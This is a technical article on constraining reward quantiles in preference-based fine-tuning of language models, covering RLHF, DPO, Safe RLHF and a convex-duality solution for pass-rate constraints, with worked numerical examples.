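# Constraining reward quantiles in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

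## Preference-based fine-tuning and why the average reward can hide bad responses

In preference-based fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model according to judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Before this stage, they train the model to predict text from a very large corpus and then, usually, to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They use comparisons largely because people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers derive a numerical score, called the reward, from the comparisons and then train the model to raise the average reward of its responses.

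However, the average reward can rise while a small share of responses stays very bad. A quantile constraint limits that share, for example by requiring that 95% of responses score at least a given value. In the standard method, the policy π is the language model, treated as a probability distribution, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The reference model π_ref is the model before preference fine-tuning.

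### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so a single ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model r, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, and then fine-tuned GPT-3 to score well on it. The contractors preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

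The step from comparisons to numbers relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, of which people's choices are a noisy reflection. If the reward is the logarithm of that strength, the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

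P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability it assigns to the choices people made, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over pairs with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

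This formula uses only differences between rewards, so the reward has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. A developer could also add a different constant for each prompt without changing any predicted preference, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the best policy for the usual training objective would stay the same too. These constants would, however, change a percentile taken across many prompts, so a threshold of, say, 0.5 has meaning only for a particular reward model with its scale already fixed. Someone who only maximises the average can ignore this complication.

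The rewards are also estimates from noisy data. The contractors who supplied the training comparisons agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers outside the models' training group, the models correctly predicted those labellers' choices about 70% of the time.

### Maximising reward while staying near the reference model

A model trained only to raise r would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

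maximise (average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. If the trained model gives zero probability to responses that made up half of the reference model's probability, and doubles the probability of all the others, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The weight β sets how much each nat lowers the objective. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty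 the trained model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

In practice, developers subtract the penalty from each response's reward and train on the result with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the expected reward. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), recent pipelines often drop that network and instead compare each response with others sampled for the same prompt, as GRPO does. Both approaches have the same objective.

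This objective has an exact solution, provided that π may be any distribution at all and not only one that a given network can represent:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The solution, called the exponential tilt, is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then normalised to sum to one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives it by setting a derivative to zero. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a tilt of this form is also the unique solution when a fixed limit on the KL divergence replaces the penalty. If one response scores β more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The reweighting is therefore drastic when β is small and slight when β is large. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian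 inference* (2022) shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the tilt, so training by reinforcement learning amounts to approaching this distribution.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the formula to do without a separate reward model. Solving the tilt for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains is a loss on preference pairs that contains only the policy and the reference model:

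−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments on the pairs the policy currently orders most wrongly. DPO needs no reinforcement-learning loop, and in its original form it needs no fresh samples from the model during training.

DPO remains in use. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the pipelines of the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The technical report *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online variant in which the current model writes two responses and a reward model ranks them, so it again needs the separate model that standard DPO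 avoids. DPO targets the same optimum as RLHF, so it optimises the same average reward.

### A higher average with a worse tail

The quantile at level α of a model's rewards is the value below which a share α of its responses fall. If 1,000 responses are sorted from lowest reward to highest, the 5th percentile (α = 0.05) is around the reward of the fiftieth response. When many responses tie, the usual convention is to take the smallest value v such that at least a share α of responses score v or less.

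If two models have the same KL divergence from the reference model, the penalty is the same for both, so an objective based on mean reward ranks them by their means. For example, if model A always scores 1.0 and model B scores 1.2 in 98% of cases and −4 in the other 2%, B's mean is 0.98 × 1.2 + 0.02 × (−4) = 1.096, and B ranks first. But B's 1st percentile is −4, compared with 1.0 for A, and B would produce about 20,000 bad responses per million. B would still rank first if its bad responses scored anything above −8.8.

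Head-to-head evaluation would not reveal the problem either. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, B's ordinary response beats A's about 55% of the time, and B still wins about 54% of comparisons overall when the 2% of its responses that almost always lose are included. The win rate, the main measure that Ouyang and colleagues report, is also an average, and it counts a catastrophic loss the same as a narrow one. The choice of percentile also matters, because the 5th percentile misses failures that make up only 2% of B's responses. B's 5th percentile is 1.2, higher than A's.

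The example compares two finished models to show what the mean permits. It does not show that maximising the mean makes the tail worse, and at the exact optimum this cannot happen. The exponential tilt multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, so probability shifts towards higher rewards and no quantile of the reward falls below its value under the reference model. However, the improvement may be too small. Suppose the reference model scores −4 in 10% of cases and 1.2 in the rest. With β = 5 the tilt cuts the bad share to about 3.8%, and with β = 2 to about 0.8%. If a developer can tolerate 1%, the first setting fails, and nothing in the objective detects this. Lowering β fixes the problem, but with a realistic spread of rewards it also changes the relative probabilities of all the acceptable responses and pushes the model towards text on which the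 reward model is less reliable. Real training only approximates the tilt, so even the guarantee that no quantile falls holds only for the exact optimum. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) starts from this insufficient control over rare, high-risk outputs and introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment, which applies quantile constraints to language models.

### Safe RLHF and the limit on expected cost

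One might blame the use of a single reward for everything, and give harm its own score and limit instead. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) took this approach. Its annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, designed so that harmful responses tend to receive a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

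The researchers wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they instead limited the expected cost, which is the average over prompts and responses. During training, a weight on the cost rises when the average exceeds the limit and falls when the average is within it.

The results were good by the standards of 2023. Over three rounds of training, starting from the small open model Alpaca-7B, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. These improvements cannot be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also added new preference data and, from the second round on, new prompts from researchers trying to provoke harmful answers. The final rate is still about one harmful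 response in 41, and it does not measure how severe those responses were.

The limit on expected cost has the same weakness as the mean reward. A failure that occurs with probability p and has cost s adds only p × s to the average, so rarer failures can be more severe without breaching the limit. For example, if every safe response has a cost of −1 and the limit is zero, failures in 1% of cases can each have a cost of up to 99, and failures in 0.1% of cases up to 999.

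Learned cost scores rarely span such a range, but less extreme scores can also offset one another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5; the average of −2.5 satisfies the limit although one of the two answers is unsafe. The paper also reports an experiment that started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost constraint did not make the model safer, as one should expect when the constraint is already met. The paper's own method counts only positive costs, so a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one, and training with it reduced the number of unsafe responses.

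Other successors of Safe RLHF also changed the constraint, but not all of them constrain the tail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for not guaranteeing how likely the trained model is to satisfy its limit. It adds a probabilistic guarantee, but the guaranteed bound is still on an average. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model and aim for lower costs at every quantile. The constraint they impose is looser. It adds up the improvements across quantiles, counting any quantile where the trained model does worse as zero, and requires the total to reach a set amount. A large gain on ordinary responses could therefore in principle satisfy the constraint even if the tail got worse.

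A percentile requirement is stricter than a limit on the average, which permits too many bad responses, but less strict than requiring every response to be safe, which Peng and colleagues regard as extremely hard and perhaps impossible. The developer specifies what share of failures is acceptable, and the quality of the other responses cannot make up for exceeding it. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues for such limits in safety-critical reinforcement learning generally, for instance at the 95% quantile of cost. A requirement on a quantile is equivalent to an ordinary limit on an expectation, although a quantile looks harder to optimise than a mean.

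## Rewriting a percentile requirement as an expectation constraint

A developer who wants the 5th percentile of the reward to be at least t wants no more than 5% of responses to score below t. The fraction of responses below t is the average of an indicator that equals 1 when a response scores below t and 0 otherwise, so the requirement is that this average be at most 0.05. For a general level α, the average must be at most α.

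1. The quantile of the reward at level α is at least t.
2. At most a share α of responses score below t, so P(r < t) ≤ α.
3. At least a share 1 − α score t or more, so P(r ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α.
4. E[1{r ≥ t}] ≥ 1 − α.

The indicator reward 1{r ≥ t} is 1 for a response whose reward reaches the threshold and 0 for any other. Its average over the policy's responses is the pass rate, so line 4 is an ordinary expectation constraint. Lines 2 to 4 are the same inequality in different notation. Only the step from line 1 to line 2 depends on which of the two definitions of a quantile is used.

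The upper quantile at level α is the largest value v such that at most a share α of responses score below v. Under this definition, lines 1 and 2 are always equivalent. P(r < v) never falls as v rises, so the thresholds that satisfy the limit are exactly those up to the quantile. The lower quantile, the usual convention given earlier, is the smallest v such that at least a share α of responses score v or less. The two differ only when exactly a share α of responses score below a gap, meaning a range of rewards that no response receives. For example, if exactly 5% of responses score −4 and the rest score 1.2, the upper 5th percentile is 1.2 and the lower one is −4. At a threshold of 1, the pass rate is 95%, but only the upper percentile reaches the threshold.

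This coincidence is too unlikely to matter with a finely graded reward model. However, when the constraint is binding, the optimal policy has a pass rate of exactly 1 − α. If the reward takes only a few values, such as ratings from 1 to 5, the two definitions can then disagree at the optimum, so the upper quantile is the safer choice.

*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2025) gives the same equivalence for a cost C with an upper limit d. C is at most d with probability at least 1 − ε exactly when its lower quantile at level 1 − ε is at most d. This version has no exceptions, because changing the sign of the cost turns its lower quantile into the upper quantile of a reward.

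### What a fixed threshold changes

Suppose policy A always scores 0, while policy B scores −4 in 20% of cases and 2 in the rest. If a system answers with B on a share w of occasions and with A otherwise, its upper 5th percentile is 0 when w is at most 25% and −4 when w is higher. Its pass rate at t = 0 is 1 − 0.2w, which falls steadily as w increases. The pass rate is the average of a fixed score that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Unlike a quantile, such an average is linear in the policy's probabilities, because it is the sum, over all responses, of each response's probability times its score.

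It follows that the policies satisfying the requirement form a convex set: if two policies each have a pass rate of at least 95%, so does every mixture of them. The usual objective with the requirement added is

maximise E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[1{r ≥ t}] ≥ 1 − α.

The mean reward is also linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so if any policy at a finite divergence satisfies the constraint, the problem has a single best solution and no inferior local optimum. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses the same structure for thresholds on secondary rewards, and notes that linear constraints leave the KL-penalised problem strongly convex. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* studies how to maximise one reward subject to constraints on secondary utilities. The indicator reward is one such utility, so existing methods for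 constrained alignment, including convex duality, apply here. However, the problem is convex in the response probabilities, which a developer can change only through a network's weights, and it is not convex in those weights.

This approach is simpler than that of Li and colleagues, who call the probability constraint computationally intractable and stress that a quantile does not have the form of an expectation. Their setting explains much of the difference. They train simulated robots whose costs accumulate over many steps, and standard methods for such tasks use the Bellman equation, which splits an expected total into the cost of the current step and the expected cost of the rest. An indicator of whether the total exceeds a limit does not split in this way, so Li and colleagues differentiate the quantile itself. The derivative contains the probability density of the cost at the quantile,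 which is hard to estimate, so they drop it and keep only the direction of the gradient. They also have to track the quantile as the policy changes. In preference-based fine-tuning, a reward model scores a finished response once, so there is no total to split, and with a fixed t, neither the density nor the tracking is necessary.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, do write their requirement as an average of indicators, but they face a different obstacle. They fine-tune a model for a new task while limiting the damage to its behaviour on a set of safety examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a desired safe answer. For each example, they measure how far the model's loss on that answer has risen above the reference model's loss, and they allow a rise of more than τ on at most a share α of the examples. The indicator for an example is 1 if the rise exceeds τ and 0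 otherwise, so its gradient with respect to the network's weights is zero wherever it is defined, and gradient descent can't use it. They therefore replace the indicator with a function that has useful gradients and is never smaller than the indicator.

The replacement constraint guarantees the original requirement but is much stricter. In the main experiments, with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the replacement function equals ten times the rise in loss, or zero where the loss has fallen. The constraint therefore limits the average rise to 0.005, counting falls as zero. A model whose loss rises by 0.2 on 4% of the examples and stays the same on the others meets the original requirement but exceeds this limit, since its average rise is 0.008. Fine-tuning against a reward model avoids this problem. There, the policy determines how often each response occurs but not its score, so the average of the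 indicators changes smoothly without any replacement.

All of this holds for a threshold t chosen in advance. A developer who wants to raise the 5th percentile as far as possible, within some limit on the KL divergence, has to search over t. For each trial value, the developer solves a convex problem to find the highest pass rate the limit allows. If that rate is at least 95%, a higher t may be possible. Otherwise, t must be lower. Halving the search interval each time narrows a range of 8 reward units to less than 0.01 in ten steps. In practice, each step could require a separate training run, so a fixed threshold takes much less compute.

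### Choosing the threshold

An absolute threshold is a reward value that is meaningful in itself, such as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. It suits a developer who must meet a standard regardless of how far the reference model falls short of it.

A relative threshold is a quantile of the reference model's own rewards. For example, a developer might require the trained model's 10th percentile to be at least as high as the reference model's 30th. With a finely graded reward, the pass rate, meaning the share of responses that reach that value, then has to rise from 70% for the reference model to 90% for the trained model. The developer doesn't have to know what a reward of, say, 0.4 means, and rescaling all the rewards in the same way doesn't change the requirement. However, if the reference model is bad enough, its 30th percentile may still be unacceptable.

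The two pass rates also determine the smallest change to the model that could suffice. On a single prompt, the change with the lowest KL divergence multiplies the probability of every passing response by one factor and that of every failing response by another. Going from a pass rate of p₀ to a higher rate p then costs

p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

For the move from 70% to 90%, this is only about 0.12 nats. A threshold can also be too easy to have any effect. If 97% of the reference model's responses already pass and the developer requires 95%, the exact optimum of the usual objective satisfies the constraint anyway, because the exponential tilt never lowers the pass rate.

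### Several quantiles and several rewards

A developer can constrain several percentiles at once. Each requirement adds a constraint of the form E[1{r_k ≥ t_j}] ≥ 1 − α_j, where r_k is one of several rewards. Each constraint defines a convex set, so their intersection is also convex. Quantile-Guided Alignment, by Wang and colleagues, lets the user specify desired improvements at any quantile of one or more rewards and enforces them during training with an augmented reward. For example, a user could raise the 5th percentile of harmlessness a lot and the median of helpfulness a little.

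Requirements on a single reward cannot contradict each other as long as the policy can produce responses that reach the highest threshold, but some may be redundant. If 95% of responses must score at least 0, also requiring half of them to score at least −1 adds nothing. In the limiting case, every quantile has its own constraint, with the reference model's quantiles as thresholds, so the trained model must do at least as well as the reference model at every quantile. Chittepu and colleagues use a related but looser condition that compares whole cost distributions.

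Requirements on several rewards can conflict. If no response to a prompt is both helpful enough and harmless enough, the two pass rates on that prompt cannot add up to more than 100%, so a requirement of 95% for each cannot be met. Even when both requirements are met, 10% of responses can still be unsatisfactory, because 5% may fail on helpfulness and a different 5% on harmlessness. A developer who wants 95% of responses to pass on both counts can use a single indicator that equals 1 only when both rewards reach their thresholds. That constraint is also linear in the policy's probabilities.

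### A reward scale without a zero

Pairwise comparisons determine each prompt's rewards only up to an additive constant, and that arbitrary constant can decide whether a response passes an absolute threshold. Suppose one reward model scores the two possible answers to a prompt 1 and −1, and another scores them −1 and −3. With a threshold of 0.5, the better answer passes under the first model and fails under the second. Both models predict the same preference with the same probability, so the comparisons cannot show which verdict is right. In a trained reward model, the constants depend on how the network happens to generalise across prompts.

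The problem remains with DPO. At the optimum, its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), differs from the original reward by β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the tilt's normalising factor. A threshold on the implicit reward would therefore still shift from prompt to prompt.

The unknown per-prompt constants also affect a threshold on an average, but less than they affect one on a percentile. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) fits several rewards with the Bradley–Terry model and sets a minimum level for some of them. If such a minimum applies to the average over all prompts, the constants only shift that average by their mean, and a single correction to the threshold would account for them. No single correction works for a percentile, because each prompt's constant can move that prompt's responses across the threshold.

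An absolute threshold therefore needs a reward scale anchored by something other than pairwise comparisons. In Safe RLHF, the cost model's scale is anchored by safe and unsafe labels, which place the boundary at zero. Ratings can also anchor a scale. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) argues that people can give ratings more easily than preferences, and mentions recent reward models trained by regression on absolute scores, such as ArmoRM and Nemotron-Reward. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) also builds on regression models with separate scores for several attributes. (The quantiles in that title describe the spread of plausible scores for one response, not the spread of rewards across a policy's responses.) For code, the share of test cases that a program passes is already an absolute reward.

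Comparisons can also supply an anchor if each prompt has a fixed baseline answer. Subtracting the baseline's reward from every other reward for that prompt removes the prompt-specific constant. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a difference of 0 then has an even chance of beating the baseline, and one with a difference of −1 has about a 27% chance. OpenAI shifted all scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0, but this does not remove the prompt-specific constants because it subtracts the same number for every prompt.

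An anchored scale can still be wrong near the threshold, where a percentile constraint depends on it most. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat the mismatch between machine scores and human judgements as a problem to correct when controlling the tail.

The alternative is to use ranks instead of absolute scores. Matrenok and colleagues replace the reward of a response with the probability that a fresh response from the reference model to the same prompt would score no higher. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change this probability, because it shifts both sides of the comparison equally. They estimate the probability by sampling reference responses for each prompt and computing the fraction that score no higher than the response being ranked. With 20 samples, the ranks come in steps of five percentage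 points, and they report that more samples improve performance.

The researchers used ranks to simplify Z(x), not to set a constraint. If the reward is continuous, the ranks of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z(x) = β(e^(1/β) − 1). For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate of Z(x) from raw rewards would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. They then maximise the average rank, which is again a mean. The even spread is also convenient for a constraint. Under the reference model, 70% of responses have a rank of at least 0.3, so requiring 90% to do so repeats the earlier move from 70% to 90%, this time with a separate reward threshold for each prompt. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) defines these prompt-specific quantiles of the reference model's reward to analyse best-of-n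 sampling, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-two already meets the 90% requirement, because the chance that both responses rank below 0.3 is only 9%. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.19 nats, somewhat more than the minimum of 0.12.

If the reward takes only a few values, many answers tie, and their ranks depend on how ties are counted. Suppose 80% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under the definition above, a correct answer has a rank of 1. *InfAlign* (2024), which also converts rewards to ranks within each prompt, counts a tie as half a win, so the same answer has a rank of 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would be easy to meet under the definition above and impossible to meet under InfAlign's.

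Ranks also lose information that a safety requirement may need. If all of the reference model's responses to a prompt are dangerous, a response with a rank of 0.9 is probably dangerous too. If they are all excellent, the constraint limits the share of responses that are merely very good. Limiting unsafe outputs therefore calls for the anchored scale, despite the extra labelling, while ranks suit a developer who has only preference data and wants consistency.

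### All prompts together or each prompt separately

A 95% pass rate can be required on average over all prompts or on each prompt separately. In the population-level constraint, E averages over prompts as well as responses, so a model that passes 99% of the time on half the prompts and 91% of the time on the rest satisfies it. The same model violates the prompt-level constraint on half the prompts. A model could even meet the population-level constraint while failing every time on 5% of prompts, in which case the constraint would not protect users who send those prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab's requirement is also an average over the safety examples, so the 5% of examples allowed to regress could all involve one kind of request.

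Optimisation makes this uneven pattern likely, because some prompts can be improved with less KL divergence from the reference model than others. Raising the pass rate on a prompt from the reference model's 70% to 95% requires at least 0.2 nats, while raising it from 1% to 95% requires at least 4.2 nats. If the reference model passes only 1% of the time on 4% of prompts, a policy can leave those prompts unimproved and still reach 95% overall by passing about 98.9% of the time on the others. This may incur a smaller KL penalty than improving every prompt, and the neglected prompts may well be the ones that led the developer to impose a constraint.

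The prompt-level and population-level constraints also differ in feasibility. *InfAlign* notes in a proof that a policy at a finite KL divergence from the reference model cannot produce any response to which the reference model gives zero probability. A prompt-level constraint is therefore feasible only if the reference model has some chance of producing a passing response to every prompt. The population-level constraint requires this for only a share 1 − α of prompts. Discarding all failing responses to such a prompt raises its pass rate to 100% and gives a KL divergence of −log p₀ nats, where p₀ is the reference model's pass rate on that prompt. Language models normally give every possible text some tiny probability, so both constraints are usually feasible in principle, and in practice the limit is how large a divergence the developer will accept. Rank thresholds make the prompt-level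 constraint much easier to satisfy. If the rewards are continuous, a rank threshold of 0.3 gives the reference model a pass rate of 70% on every prompt, and the minimum KL divergence needed to reach 90% is the same for every prompt.

The choice between ranks and absolute scores is still separate from the choice between the two levels, since one can average the pass rate of ranks over all prompts or require an absolute score on each prompt. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* sets thresholds for each prompt and enforces them while the model generates a response, so it only has to satisfy the constraints for the current prompt. A method that changes the model's weights has to satisfy the constraints for all prompts at once, including prompts that never appeared in training.

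A similar gap exists in conformal prediction, which gives each prediction a range that contains the true value with a chosen frequency. The standard guarantee applies to the population as a whole, so the ranges can be too narrow for some kinds of case and too wide for others. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) proposes a weighted form of quantile regression intended to bring the frequency closer to its target for individual cases.

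A developer can also compromise between the two levels by dividing the prompts into groups, for instance by topic or language, and requiring a 95% pass rate within each group. This adds only one linear constraint per group and prevents a high pass rate on everyday questions from making up for failures on medical ones.

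## Solving the constrained problem by convex duality

Suppose a developer has m requirements, each with a reward r_i, a threshold t_i and a tolerated share of failures α_i. The problem is then

maximise E[r₀] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[1_i] ≥ 1 − α_i for i = 1, …, m.

Here r₀ is the reward to maximise, and 1_i is short for the indicator reward 1{r_i ≥ t_i}. Any r_i may equal r₀. The constraints apply at the population level.

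Searching directly over all distributions of text is infeasible, but convex duality reduces the problem to a search over m non-negative multipliers and gives the best policy as a formula in them. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this reduction for a model whose average safety score must exceed the reference model's by a set margin. The derivation requires only a bounded score, so it also covers indicator rewards.

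### From constraints to a weighted reward

The first step is to give each constraint a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 and add its surplus, times the multiplier, to the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r₀] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ λ_i (E[1_i] − (1 − α_i)).

Each added term is positive if the policy exceeds the required pass rate and negative if it falls short. Collecting the rewards gives

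L(π, λ) = E[r₀ + Σ λ_i 1_i] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − Σ λ_i (1 − α_i).

For fixed multipliers, the last sum is a constant, and the rest is the usual KL-penalised objective with r₀ + Σ λ_i 1_i as the reward. This is the weighted reward. The policy that maximises the Lagrangian is therefore its exponential tilt:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r₀ + Σ λ_i 1_i)/β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) is the average of the exponential over the reference model's responses to x. A response that reaches t_i gets an extra factor of e^(λ_i/β), whether it clears the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin. Among responses to the same prompt that pass the same thresholds, only r₀ changes the relative probabilities.

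### The dual function

The dual function D(λ) is the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies, which is its value at π_λ. Taking the logarithm of the tilt gives

β log(π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r₀ + Σ λ_i 1_i − β log Z_λ(x).

Averaged over the responses of π_λ, the left side is β times the KL divergence. The average weighted reward minus the KL penalty is therefore β E_x log Z_λ(x), and

D(λ) = β E_x log E_ref[exp((r₀ + Σ λ_i 1_i)/β)] − Σ λ_i (1 − α_i).

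Only the reference model appears in this formula, so a developer can evaluate D without training anything. The arbitrary per-prompt constants in r₀ shift D by the same amount at every λ, so they don't change the location of its minimum.

For a policy that satisfies the constraints, every term added to the objective is at least zero. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best value any such policy can reach, and minimising D over λ ≥ 0 gives the tightest bound.

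This minimisation is easy because D is convex. For any fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a linear function of the multipliers plus a constant, and the maximum of a family of such functions is always convex. (The appendix by Huang and colleagues has "minimum" here, which must be a slip.) The gradient is also simple:

∂D/∂λ_i = E_{π_λ}[1_i] − (1 − α_i).

This is the pass rate of π_λ minus the required pass rate. Gradient descent therefore raises a multiplier when the pass rate is too low and lowers it when the pass rate is too high. At the minimum, a multiplier is zero if the pass rate exceeds the requirement, so it can be positive only if the two are equal. This property is called complementary slackness.

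The multipliers must not be negative. Suppose that r₀ = 0 and β = 1, the developer requires a 95% pass rate, and 97% of the reference model's responses pass. Without the restriction, the minimum of D would be at λ ≈ −0.53, and the weighted reward would penalise passing responses until the pass rate fell to 95%. Huang and colleagues point out that an earlier method omitted the restriction and so might not solve the original problem.

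*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiplier for a limit on expected cost as a shadow price. The multiplier λ for a required pass rate can be read the same way, since raising the required rate by one percentage point lowers the best achievable value of the objective by about 0.01λ.

### One requirement on one prompt

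For a single prompt with r₀ = 0 and β = 1, the only aim besides the constraint is to stay near the reference model. The reference model's pass rate is 80%, and the developer requires 95%. The tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e^λ. The odds must rise from 4 (80 to 20) to 19 (95 to 5), so e^λ = 19/4 = 4.75 and λ ≈ 1.56.

The normalising factor is 0.8 × 4.75 + 0.2 = 4. The probability of every passing response is therefore multiplied by 4.75/4 ≈ 1.19, and that of every failing response by 1/4. The KL divergence is 0.95 log 1.1875 + 0.05 log 0.25 ≈ 0.094 nats. Minimising the dual function leads to the same solution:

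| λ | Pass rate of π_λ | Gradient | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | −0.150 | 0 |
| 1 | 91.6% | −0.034 | −0.085 |
| 1.56 | 95.0% | 0 | −0.094 |
| 2 | 96.7% | +0.017 | −0.090 |

With r₀ = 0 and β = 1, the objective is minus the KL divergence, so it equals −0.094 for the policy found above. The minimum of D is also −0.094, so no policy that satisfies the constraint can achieve a higher value.

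If β were 0.1, λ would be about 0.156 and the policy would be the same, because the tilt depends only on λ/β. A main reward r₀ changes the starting odds. If tilting by r₀ alone already raised the pass rate to 90%, the odds would only have to rise from 9 to 19, and λ would be about 0.75β.

With a single constraint, the pass rate never falls as λ rises, so binary search finds the multiplier. Gradient descent also works. The second derivative of D is the variance of the indicator under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β. An indicator's variance is at most 1/4, so a step of 4β times the gradient never overshoots the minimum. However, D is much flatter where nearly all responses pass. In the example, each step close to the solution removes about 19% of the remaining error. With a required pass rate of 99.9%, it would remove only 0.4%, so binary search is better for strict requirements.

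### Strong duality and feasibility

In the example, the minimum of D equals the best value of the constrained problem. This equality, called strong duality, holds whenever the problem is strictly feasible (Slater's condition), meaning that a single policy at a finite KL divergence exceeds all the required pass rates at once, by any margin. The best policy is then π_λ at the multipliers that minimise D.

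A strictly feasible policy also limits how large the multipliers can be. Suppose it exceeds a single required pass rate by ρ and reaches the value J on the original objective. At the best multiplier λ*, D is at most D(0), because λ* minimises D, and at least J + λ*ρ, because that is the value of the Lagrangian for this policy. It follows that

λ* ≤ (D(0) − J)/ρ.

In the example, a policy that discards every failing response exceeds the requirement by 0.05 and has J = log 0.8 ≈ −0.223, so λ* is at most about 4.5. Halving the interval from 0 to 4.5 nine times then locates λ* to within 0.01. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives the corresponding bound on Σ ρ_i λ_i for several constraints.

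If the reference model never produces a passing response to the only prompt, no tilt can raise the pass rate, because multiplying zero by e^(λ/β) still gives zero. The gradient equals −(1 − α) at every λ, so D falls without limit as λ grows. During the minimisation, the multiplier would grow at every step while the pass rate stayed at zero.

With many prompts, feasibility depends on the share q of prompts on which the reference model never passes. If q is greater than α, the constraint is infeasible and the multiplier grows without bound. If q is less than α, the constraint is strictly feasible. If q = α, a policy satisfies the constraint only if it always passes on all the other prompts, and the tilt approaches such a policy only as λ goes to infinity. The same limit is needed when a developer requires a 100% pass rate and the reference model sometimes fails.

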